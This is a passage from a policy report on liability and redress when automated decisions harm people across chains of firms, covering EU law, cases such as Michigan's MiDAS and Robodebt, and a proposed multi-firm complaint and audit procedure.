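The directive fits a chain of software firms well. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component was integrated under the latter's control. A model that a platform rents through an interface could be such a component. Each firm is liable for the full loss, and none can use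 a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. A maker also remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls, even if the product was safe when first sold.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

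In the hospital example, a new version of a voice-to-text model distorted patients' sepsis scores. An injured patient could sue the makers of both the sepsis product and the voice-to-text model without first knowing which of them caused the error.

The payroll applicant has no such claim because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Lost wages count if they result from one of these harms, as when an injured patient cannot work. Wages from a job the applicant never got do not count, and neither does the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere after a bank wrongly refuses a cheaper loan. The directive's preamble states that purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

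An applicant who developed diagnosed depression after a rejection could argue that the illness is psychological harm. But they would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the rejection caused the illness. Even then, compensation would cover the illness and its consequences, not the lost job.

### The liability law that the EU withdrew

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant for cases like this one. When the European Commission proposed it in September 2022, the Commission gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example of a harm for which people would find it easier to get compensation. The directive would have let each country decide what kinds of harm its courts compensate, instead of setting a short list as the Product Liability Directive does.

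It would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presume that a firm had broken the duty in question if it refused. If a claimant proved that a firm was at fault, the court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. Suppose the payroll applicant had shown that the platform broke a legal duty to test the new version of its model. The court could then have presumed that this failure led to the score of 64, and the platform would have had to show that the applicant would have scored below 70 anyway.

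The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German member leading the European Parliament's work on it, objected that withdrawal would leave people with legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies. Supporters of the proposal warned that claimants would face 27 sets of national rules, most written for harm caused by people whose actions a court can examine.

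Industry groups and some governments thought the directive unnecessary now that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive had been adopted, and feared it would add cost and complexity. Consumer organisations thought it did too little, because claimants would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault. They wanted firms to be liable for harm whether or not they were at fault.

The payroll applicant probably lost less from the withdrawal than the Commission's example suggests. The presumption would have helped only after the applicant had proved a fault, and most of the relevant duties for recruitment systems do not apply until December 2027. In countries such as Germany, where general negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, the applicant would still have needed another basis for the claim, such as discrimination law. The proposal was written before the AI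 Act had rules for general-purpose models, so its disclosure orders might not have reached the model provider. The greater loss was the power to order the platform to disclose evidence, since without the platform's logs and test results many applicants cannot find out whether they have a claim worth bringing.

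## Cases in which redress failed

People have tried most of these routes against chains of firms, usually with poor results. Michigan's false fraud accusations are an unusually well-documented example because the people accused sued both the public agency and the companies that had worked on its software.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits fraudulently. FAST Enterprises adapted its commercial software for the agency, CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project, and SAS Institute supplied additional software.

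MiDAS followed fixed rules. According to the Sixth Circuit's federal appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the system sent a questionnaire to anyone whose claim it flagged, and treated a failure to reply or certain multiple-choice answers as fraud. The person then had 30 days to protest to the agency, and could appeal further to a judge, a commission and the state courts. If nobody protested in time, the finding became final. The agency could then demand repayment and penalties, refuse new benefits, or take money from wages and tax refunds.

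Michigan's unemployment agency sometimes took people's money months or years after the finding, when it was too late to appeal. *Caught in unemployment insurance "mess," Garden City man fined $25,000* (Michigan Public, 2017) reports that people often did not know what they had supposedly done. Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that when people did challenge the agency, it could not produce evidence for its accusations. By then some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

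Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015 and an error rate of 93% in the state's first review. That review covered about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone. A fuller review later in 2017 found that 85% of the software's own decisions were wrong, as were 44% of those in which an employee had taken part. Carr puts the number of people falsely accused at about 40,000.

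The agency stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after years of public criticism. Some of those accused began a class action against the agency that year, but the state did not announce a settlement until October 2022. The State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records final approval of the $20 million settlement, with payments due in early 2024.

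Most of the 40,000 got no share of the settlement. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. That left 8,205 people. Of these, 3,206 filed claims, and they made up about 8% of everyone falsely accused. If the settlement had been divided equally, each of them would have received about $6,240 before legal fees, but people who had suffered most were due more. The state had separately refunded some of the money it took, but Carr notes that many people spent their refunds on the lawyers they had needed to appeal.

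### What the Michigan contractors paid

Patti Jo Cahoo and others sued the three contractors and 19 agency employees in federal court in March 2017. SAS left the case first. BSP (2020), the law firm that defended SAS, reports that the court found neither SAS nor its software had any part in the plaintiffs' claimed injuries.

FAST and CSG argued that, as private companies, they could not violate constitutional rights that protect people against the government. Judge David Lawson of the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*. The contractors' staff worked alongside state employees, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager, so the companies were involved closely enough in the state's conduct to be sued with it. This reasoning would not help the payroll applicant, whose employer is a private company.

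The plaintiffs still had to prove what each company had done. FAST's contract required it to produce templates for all the letters MiDAS sent. The state manager who led the project testified that some FAST employees had helped write the wording, while two agency witnesses said no contractor had. FAST also argued that the agency had treated silence as fraud before hiring FAST, and the judge agreed. CSG said it had managed procedure and left the rules to the agency.

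The letters' effect on individuals was just as hard to establish. The remaining plaintiffs said they had not seen the letters or did not remember them. But the agency's files showed that somebody had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings.

The court refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone else, leaving only four individual claims. In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that letters and appeal rights like these were inadequate. It stressed that none of the four had lost ongoing benefits and that the agency had sent them notices before taking any money.

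The four then settled their pending claims against FAST and CSG for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. That averages $45,000 each before any fees. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would have won at trial. No court decided whether either contractor was liable, so the next claimant has little to rely on beyond the ruling that such companies can be sued. The agency has since hired another contractor, Deloitte, to replace MiDAS.

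### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. Uber periodically asked him for a selfie through its app and checked it with Microsoft's facial recognition technology. In 2021 Uber removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" between his photographs.

Manjang asked Uber to have a person look at the pictures, but the request did not get his account restored. He then brought a discrimination claim in an employment tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality body, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union helped fund the claim. Both were concerned that Uber had not told him how the process worked or given him an effective way to challenge it. Uber tried to have the claim thrown out early but failed.

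The parties settled in March 2024, before the full hearing and nearly three years after Manjang lost his account. Uber paid an undisclosed sum, and Manjang was working for Uber Eats again. Uber maintained that its checks included robust human review and that automated face verification was not the reason he temporarily lost access.

Microsoft was not a party to the claim. It could have helped to explain how well its technology recognised Black faces, but only Uber could reopen the account. A trial might have required the disclosure of figures on how often the checks failed for couriers of different races. Manjang obtained a settlement without that evidence, so other couriers learned little they could use.

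### Intuit, HireVue and the missing captions

The same gap in evidence appeared in a complaint from Colorado. A deaf Indigenous woman, known publicly as D.K., worked for the software company Intuit and applied in 2024 for promotion to a seasonal manager's job. Intuit required a recorded video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, D.K. asked for a human captioner and Intuit refused. She was rejected and advised in feedback to practise "active listening".

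In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers complained on D.K.'s behalf to Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC. They named both Intuit and HireVue, and argued that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and speakers of some English dialects. Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it accommodates all applicants. HireVue said Intuit had not used an AI assessment in this interview.

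If HireVue is right, the argument about biased scoring fails, but the argument about captions does not, because an employer must consider a reasonable request for help whether software or a manager assesses the interview. D.K. could prove the request and the refusal from her own emails, but the companies held any proof that software had scored her. No outcome or payment appears to have been made public. Federal law keeps EEOC complaints confidential unless the case reaches court, so an agency could close this one, or the parties could settle it, without the public finding out.

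### Shoppers flagged by Facewatch

Facewatch supplies facial recognition to British shops. It keeps a watchlist of people whom shops have reported for theft or other offences, and alerts staff when a camera matches a customer to someone on it. Staff then decide what to do. Three people had similar experiences with the system, for different reasons.

A woman the BBC called Sara went into a Home Bargains shop in 2024. Staff called her a thief, searched her bag and made her leave. Facewatch, whose system had matched her to somebody else, later wrote to acknowledge the mistake.

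Danielle Horan, by contrast, was on the list. Two Home Bargains shops in the Manchester area turned her away in 2025 because someone had reported her for stealing about £10 worth of toilet paper. She checked her bank account, found that she had paid, and pressed both companies until a review confirmed it. More accurate face matching would not have helped her, because the software had recognised her correctly.

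In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in London mistook Warren Rajah for another customer who was the subject of an alert, and told him to leave. Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport to confirm that he was not on the watchlist. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

| Person | What was wrong | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Sara | The match | Facewatch |
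| Danielle Horan | The shop's report of a theft | The shop and Facewatch |
| Warren Rajah | The staff's choice of whom to approach | The shop |

The shopper at the door cannot tell these errors apart, and staff who receive an alert may not be able to either. Correction took days or weeks, faster than in the other cases. Facewatch controls the watchlist, so it can remove an entry for every shop at once, and the shoppers could prove who they were or what they had bought. A payroll applicant has no similar proof that a score of 64 is wrong.

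In March 2023 the regulator, the ICO, closed an investigation of Facewatch without a penalty after the company agreed to changes such as concentrating on repeat or serious offenders. All three incidents came later. The ICO's decision dealt with the system as a whole and could not ensure that a shop assistant would check a report or a face before acting. Neither Sara nor Horan is known to have received compensation.

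### Nursing care and the nH Predict algorithm

In the United States, UnitedHealth sells private Medicare Advantage insurance and owns naviHealth, which it bought in 2020 and has since renamed. naviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with earlier ones.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care after a few weeks. His family appealed without success and paid roughly $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died the following year. His estate and other patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. They allege that the insurer used an AI tool to override doctors, and that patients who won an appeal could soon receive another refusal.

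UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for staff and does not make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs say the tool is wrong 90% of the time, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. As with insurers' appeal figures generally, the reversals are a poor guide to the refusals that nobody appealed. The plaintiffs need evidence of what happened in those cases, and the companies hold it.

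In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Claims for breach of contract survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing every stage of the Medicare appeals process before suing. Pi and colleagues report that in September 2025 a judge rejected the insurer's attempt to limit the evidence it had to disclose, and they list the case as continuing in 2026. The lawsuit has not yet produced any compensation.

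Common ownership has not made this chain of firms much easier to challenge, although the plaintiffs at least know whom to sue. Their greatest advantage over the payroll applicant is their insurance contract, in which the insurer promised that doctors would decide. They could therefore bring a claim without having to prove that the algorithm was faulty.

### What went wrong without a chain

Two government scandals help show how many of these failures come from having several firms involved. The Dutch tax authority ran its own checks on childcare benefits and used a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a reason for suspicion. Officials often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing contribution to the childcare bill. Parents knew which body had made the demand and could challenge it in court, but the highest administrative court upheld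 the all-or-nothing rule behind these demands until October 2019.

Journalists, members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry eventually forced a change, and the government resigned in January 2021. It had promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. Pi and colleagues write that compensation was still under way in 2026, more than a decade after some of the demands.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against benefit recipients without needing a predictive model. From 2015 the government divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had correctly reported no income while unemployed, the system could treat them as overpaid.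 They then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

Some people won challenges to debts raised by Australia's Robodebt scheme. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, and other people could not easily rely on such rulings because they were not normally published. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars and settled a class action for A$112 million. In September 2025, two years after a royal commission condemned the scheme, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

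Late notice, a burden of proof on the person accused, and individual victories that leave the rule in place can therefore occur without a chain of firms. Having a single responsible body also does not guarantee that a faulty system will be stopped quickly. Michigan switched off its automatic fraud findings in under two years, whereas Robodebt continued for more than four.

When several firms stand behind a decision, the parties also dispute each firm's role. Cahoo's lawyers spent years arguing over whether the contractors were part of the state's action and who had written a letter. D.K. faced a denial that AI had assessed the interview at all. The evidence may also belong to a company that the affected person has not sued, as it did with Microsoft. Private software companies also seldom face the political pressure that governments do. Voters and members of parliament could put pressure on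 the Dutch and Australian governments, and an inquiry could make ministers and officials testify.

### How organisations respond to challenges

Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about harm involving AI, for words such as "lawsuit" and "protest". They added cases from the news and two earlier studies, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept 43 in which identifiable people had made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded all 43, and two others each checked half.

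Defending the algorithm is the most common response they describe, recorded in 20 of the 43 cases. Denying responsibility appears in 15, made up of only 3 of the 17 or so cases that were mainly about public bodies and 12 of the other 26. This fits the comparison with the Dutch and Australian scandals, since an agency that runs its own scheme has nobody else to blame. The cases are few and were deliberately chosen to vary, so they cannot show how large the difference is in general.

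Organisations abandoned the disputed system in 16 of the 43 cases, but people received compensation or got back what they had lost in only seven. That count may be too high, because the study's summary describes one of the seven, a wage dispute at McDonald's, as unresolved. The other 36 cases were not all failures, since some challengers never wanted money.

Four disputes ended within the year they began, including the one over the algorithm that lowered British students' A-level grades in 2020. In each, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the organisation had an easy alternative. The payroll employer also has an easy alternative, because a recruiter can read the applications, but the applicant has no visible harm that anyone can trace.

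A formal victory may also change little. People in Idaho sued the state in 2012 over a secret formula for setting disabled people's care budgets. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays, and the replacement was still unfinished in 2026.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the same database on a larger scale. They used 4,743 reports to analyse who built, used and was harmed by the systems in all 962 incidents recorded by March 2025. They then closely examined the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had marked at least one report as a response. Of 163 such reports, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Most of the others were comments to journalists, or reactions from parents, politicians and other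 outsiders.

Job applicants are what the study calls participants, people who encounter AI only because they are trying to do something else. In 25% of incidents that harmed participants, the developer and deployer were different organisations, and in 32% the developer could not be identified. The researchers found no responses to the incidents in which another business had deployed a large technology company's language model. The payroll applicant is in that situation, although the database is built from news reports and could miss private replies.

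Richards and colleagues also conclude that having identifiable responsible parties does not lead to better accountability. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. But incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, make up 29% of those with a response, because the editors counted so many reactions from outsiders as responses. Without these incidents, the two shares are about 50% and 46%. The figures therefore give no sign that a single firm responds more readily than a chain of firms, and are at most weak evidence that it responds less readily.

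The two studies are not independent, since Pi and colleagues drew candidate cases from the 48 incidents that Richards and colleagues had examined. Both also depend heavily on English-language news. Courts and journalists produced most of the evidence about MiDAS, Uber Eats, HireVue, Facewatch and nH Predict. There is no record of an applicant who never learns that software rejected them, or of an employer that promptly apologises and offers an interview. Unrecorded failures probably far outnumber unrecorded successes, because so few people learn enough to complain, but nobody has counted either.

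| Case | Where redress broke down | What moved it | Time taken | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS: the state | Notice and appeal | Public criticism, then a class action | About nine years from lawsuit to payment | $20 million, for 3,206 claimants |
| MiDAS: the contractors | Proving which company did what | A settlement with four people | More than six years from the lawsuit | $180,000 |
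| Manjang and Uber Eats | Human review | A tribunal claim with outside funding | Nearly three years | Undisclosed |
| D.K., Intuit and HireVue | The request for captions, then finding out whether AI was used | Nothing yet, as far as is known | Since 2024 | None known |
| Facewatch | Checks before staff acted | The shoppers' own proof, and publicity | Days or weeks | A £75 voucher in one case |
| nH Predict | Appeals, then access to evidence | A lawsuit, still continuing | Since 2022 for the Lokken family | None from the lawsuit |
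| Dutch childcare benefits | Appeals to the courts | Journalists and parliament | More than a decade for some parents | At least €30,000 for each eligible parent |
| Robodebt | Applying individual rulings to everyone | A test case and class actions | More than four years to stop the scheme | Refunds, A$112 million, and a further A$475 million agreed |

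## Designing and testing a complaint procedure that spans several firms

In many of these cases, the affected people had to work out which firm had done what. A shared complaint procedure would give that job to the employer, the platform and the model provider. Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would make failures easy to isolate and correct, but add that people built these chains and can design them differently. No firms in such a chain appear to have built a complete shared procedure, so its design has to draw on separate proposals and on experience with other kinds of complaints.

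### The United Nations criteria

The usual starting point is the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts.

| Criterion | What it requires | In the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the procedure, and no party can interfere with it | The manager who set the cut-off does not decide the appeal |
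| Accessible | People know about it and get help with barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal | The rejection email links to the complaint form |
| Predictable | Each stage has a known time frame | The acknowledgement gives a date for the decision |
| Equitable | Complainants have reasonable access to information and advice | The applicant sees the text that the model read |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public can see how the procedure performs | The employer publishes the number of appeals and their results |
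| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | A corrected score does not repeat unlawful discrimination |
| A source of continuous learning | Complaints help to prevent later harm | The platform looks for the same fault in other applications |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The people who will use the procedure help to design it | Job seekers and trade unions try the form before it goes live |

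The last criterion applies only to procedures that businesses help to run. According to the official commentary, a company that is the subject of a complaint cannot legitimately decide the outcome alone. The two sides should try to agree, and an independent third party should decide if they cannot.

In 2025 a United Nations working group explained how the principles apply to businesses that use AI but do not develop it, such as the logistics company. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers the whole chain. Under it, a firm that caused or contributed to a harm should help to remedy it, while a firm linked to the harm only through a business partner should use its influence over that partner. The employer clearly belongs in the first group, but a model provider would probably argue that it belongs in the second.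 The guidance is voluntary. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the campaign network OECD Watch calls it useful but disappointing because it does not identify many of the risks.

The UN criteria mostly describe a good process. An earlier UN report, A/72/162, noted that the principles list these criteria without explaining what counts as an effective remedy. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert meeting report*, specialists also doubted that universal criteria were useful for such different procedures. An employer could meet most of the eight criteria and still correct very few wrong decisions, so it also needs to measure results.

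### One place to complain

The applicant may know only the employer's name, so the employer should receive the complaint. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) suggests instead that people complain directly to the system's provider, where a Complaint Oversight Officer oversees the process and complaints help to improve the product. In the payroll case, the complaint would then go to the platform, which can fix the scoring but cannot offer an interview. The employer's form could serve both purposes by automatically sending the platform a copy.

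A complaint form achieves little if the complaint goes to the wrong person. For example, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city whose caseworkers use Avola, a rule-based tool from an outside contractor, to help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The city gives complaints to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may well trust the tool's result again if they trusted it the first time.

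Small employers with no spare staff could still handle appeals, because most of the work is in setting up the procedure, which the platform can do once for all its customers. If 1% of rejected applicants appeal, an employer that rejects 200 people a year will receive two appeals, or half an hour's work at fifteen minutes each. Under Principle 29, businesses can also run a procedure together or use an outside expert. Twenty small employers could share one reviewer, who would be more independent than a reviewer who also does all of a company's hiring.

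Employers may also worry about false complaints, especially now that applicants can have AI write them in bulk. Requiring the reference number from the rejection email would limit people to one appeal per decision, without making them prove anything first. A forged certificate is no harder to detect in an appeal than in an application. Charging a fee or penalising people whose appeals fail would deter honest complainants too.

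### A shared reference and three records

The reference should be a random code, such as K7QM-42RT, that identifies the decision but not the person. The platform stores the code with the application and attaches it to its request to the model provider. No single firm can arrange this shared reference, which Mahale calls a common join key.

| Firm | What it stores under the reference |
|---|---|
| Employer | The CV as uploaded, the job criteria, the cut-off, the outcome and the role of anyone who reviewed it |
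| Platform | The text it extracted, its instructions to the model, the score and the version of its software |
| Model provider | The model version, the settings, the time, and a hash of the request and the answer |

A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Even a small change to the text produces a different code. The model provider can therefore delete the CV and keep only the hash. If the platform later produces a version that includes the payroll certificate and claims that the model read it, the reviewer can compare that version's hash with the one the provider kept. If the two do not match, the model read something else.

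Most of this takes little space to store. At 50 kilobytes per application, a million records would take up 50 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Mahale's largest storage requirement is for the probabilities from which the model chose each word or part of a word. With 100,000 possible choices at each of 300 steps, and two bytes per probability, these would take up 60 megabytes per application, or 60 terabytes for a million. Mahale expects firms to resist keeping them, and accepts that an investigator could still estimate what caused a decision without them, though less precisely.

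The privacy objection is more serious. Mahale wants firms to keep these records for ten years, as long as the technical documentation, but does not settle how this fits with data protection law, which forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Ten years is hard to justify for a rejected CV. The firms could keep the full record until the time limits for complaints and lawsuits have passed, then delete the CV and keep the score, the versions and the hashes. Six months may be too short for keeping the full record, since some US applicants have 300 days to complain to the EEOC. Once someone complains, the firms should delete nothing until the case ends.

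Platforms will also object that the record exposes trade secrets in their instructions to the model. The applicant can receive a summary of the criteria, while a reviewer bound by confidentiality reads the full text and checks that the summary is accurate. Abiri argues that reviewers need guaranteed access to this material whenever the reasons for a decision depend on it.

### Deadlines for each firm

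Whether the applicant deserves an interview and why the score was 64 are separate questions. A recruiter can answer the first by reading the application, while the second may take weeks and involve all three firms. The procedure should not make the applicant wait for both answers. One possible timetable is:

| Working day | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | Acknowledge the complaint, hold an interview place and alert the platform |
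| 3 | Platform | Send its record to the reviewer |
| 5 | Employer's reviewer | Decide whether to invite the applicant |
| 10 | Platform | Try to reproduce the error and report the result |
| 15 | Model provider | Answer the platform about any fault that it has reproduced in the model |
| 20 | Employer | Tell the applicant what went wrong and what has changed |

The contracts between the firms should set these deadlines and a consequence for missing them. If the platform has not sent its record by the third day, the reviewer should decide without the score. Similarly, US credit reporting agencies must delete disputed entries that they cannot verify. Abiri adds that silence should not count as a refusal, so an employer that misses the fifth-day deadline should have to offer the interview or pass the case to an outside reviewer.

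A small platform may be unable to make a large model provider accept any deadline. Several platforms could ask for the same clause through a trade association, if they comply with competition law. GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) summarizes the UN group's recommendations, including that businesses collaborate across sectors to increase their leverage. If the provider still refuses, the platform can itself record the model version and test the model through the paid interface. It would not have the provider's explanation, but it could still meet its own deadlines to the employer.

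### Holding the decision

The reviewer needs the power to suspend a rejection briefly, because an interview is of little use once somebody else has the job. The employer can hold one interview place while the other interviews continue, and the hold can end automatically after five working days. These limits address the objection managers will raise, that weak complaints could delay hiring. If 1% of the 1,700 automatically rejected applicants appeal, there will be 17 appeals, and the employer cannot reserve a place for each. It could reserve two or three places and offer them to the strongest applicants whose appeals succeed.

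Suspending a decision helps people more when they already have what it would take away. A benefits agency can continue payments and postpone collecting an alleged debt until someone has reviewed the case. It may never recover some of the money it pays out, but wrongly accused people won't lose their income while they wait. A bank cannot lend money provisionally, but it can keep the advertised interest rate available in the meantime.

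If the platform reproduces a fault that affects many people, the employer should switch off automatic rejection until the platform has corrected the fault. The contract should let the employer do this without paying a penalty.

### Finding everyone with the same fault

Most people affected by a fault will never complain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes algorithmic harm as usually small for each person but large in total, the kind of harm that individual complaint procedures handle worst.

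A case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, shows how much a single complaint can uncover. The company rejected an older applicant, who reapplied with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The EEOC sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay more than 200 rejected applicants a total of $365,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

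A chain of firms can easily miss such a pattern. In the Dutch city, the official assessment of Avola gave no error rate and said errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The city sent incident reports to the contractor, but it was unclear whether these described people's cases or only technical problems. De Troya and colleagues conclude that staff may never analyse complaints together, in which case nobody would ask the contractor to correct a recurring error. They identified this possible failure from documents, interviews and workshops, but did not observe it. They did not speak to the contractor, which may do its own checks.

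The platform should start searching for other people affected as soon as it can reproduce a fault, even if few people have complained. In the payroll case, it would send each employer a list of the applicants who fell below the cut-off because the new version penalised career gaps, and recruiters would reread those applications.

Searching old CVs puts applicants' privacy at risk, because a career gap may reveal an illness. The platform can reduce that risk by searching only employment dates, scores and model versions, and only in records it still lawfully holds. The firms' fear of lawsuits is harder to overcome. If a search finds 400 wrongly rejected people, each of them might bring a claim, so a firm has a reason to search narrowly or not at all. A contractual duty to notify every affected employer would help, especially if an outside auditor can check the search.

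### Paying people who cannot get the job back

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI harm, describes compensation as the only response that gives affected people a direct material remedy. AI companies were the main providers of compensation, which they gave in 53 cases. They more often removed content or recalled products (97 cases), but these measures can leave the underlying fault in place.

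A shared fund could pay a fixed sum to people who were wrongly rejected for jobs that are no longer open, then recover the money from the firm responsible. Applicants would not have to prove which firm that was. Suppose 300 of 10,000 rejected applicants each receive €500. The fund would need €150,000, or €15 for every rejected application. That is 1,500 times what a model provider would earn from scoring a CV if it charged one cent. Platforms could fairly call this unaffordable, but the fund would also give them a strong reason to test each new model version before using it. At one cent per CV, a test on 500 pairs of CVs would cost €10 plus staff time.

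Insurance could spread the cost, although an insured firm may take less care. To discourage this, the insurer can require test results and make the firm pay the first part of each claim. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies, so employers should check what their own policies cover.

Accepting a payment should not prevent the applicant from suing, because the UN principles do not allow a company's procedure to block access to the courts. To avoid paying twice, the firms can ask a court to deduct the payment from any damages.

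### How to measure success

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) proposes judging responsible AI by whether people can challenge decisions and obtain a remedy. The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of that ability.

Suppose employers using one platform reject 10,000 people, 800 of them wrongly. Of the 100 people who appeal, 60 were wrongly rejected, and 48 of those 60 win. If none of the other 40 win, 48% of appeals succeed, but the procedure has corrected only 48 of the 800 wrong decisions, or 6%.

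Suppose half of the 800 errors come from one fault in the model. The platform traces the fault, and the employers correctly redo all 400 cases. If appeals are spread evenly between this fault and other causes, 24 of the 48 successful appeals concern other errors. The total number of errors corrected is then 400 + 24 = 424.

| | Appeals only | Appeals and a search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 800 | 800 |
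| Corrected by the search | 0 | 400 |
| Corrected only by an appeal | 48 | 24 |
| Total corrected | 48 | 424 |
| Share corrected | 6% | 53% |

Better reviewers alone could not achieve this. Even if all 60 justified appeals succeeded, the share of errors corrected would rise only to 7.5%, because the other 740 wrongly rejected people never appealed. A search that found only 280 of the 400 cases would raise the share to 39%, or about 311 errors, if appeals corrected 6% of the remaining 520.

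The example also shows why the platform has to collect the results. If the rejections came from 50 employers, each would see about one successful appeal on average. Only 24 of those appeals would involve the shared fault, so at least 26 employers would see none of those 24.

In practice nobody knows that 800 decisions are wrong, so the firms have to estimate the number. Reviewers could reread a random sample of 500 rejections without seeing the scores. If they judged 40 of them, or 8%, to be wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5.6% to 10.4%, or between 560 and 1,040 wrong decisions among the 10,000. The 48 successful appeals would then have corrected between 4.6% and 8.6% of the wrong decisions. Rereading the sample would take about 83 hours at ten minutes per application. Reviewers make mistakes too, so a second person should read at least some of the same applications.

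The firms should also publish how many corrections came while the job was still open. Abiri recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules.

### Tests an auditor could run

Abiri warns that organisations can gain credit for appeal procedures that change little in practice. An auditor should therefore test the procedure as well as read the policy. Senior managers need to approve the tests, but the staff who handle complaints should not know which cases are tests. The auditor should withdraw each test application before it takes a real person's place.

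1. File trial complaints through every channel, and count how many reach someone who can reopen the application. The test calls to New York City's hotline that DLA Piper describes are a precedent.
2. Choose 20 decision references at random and ask all three firms for their records. Check that the records arrive on time and that the hashes match.
3. Give reviewers a strong application with a low score and a weak one with a high score, and see whether they follow the scores.
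4. Put the same known error into test applications to two employers, but complain to only one. See whether the platform finds the other application.
5. Have independent reviewers reread a random sample of rejections that nobody appealed.
6. Ask people who won their appeals whether they received the interview or payment. With their permission, submit the same CV again and see whether the platform still rejects it.
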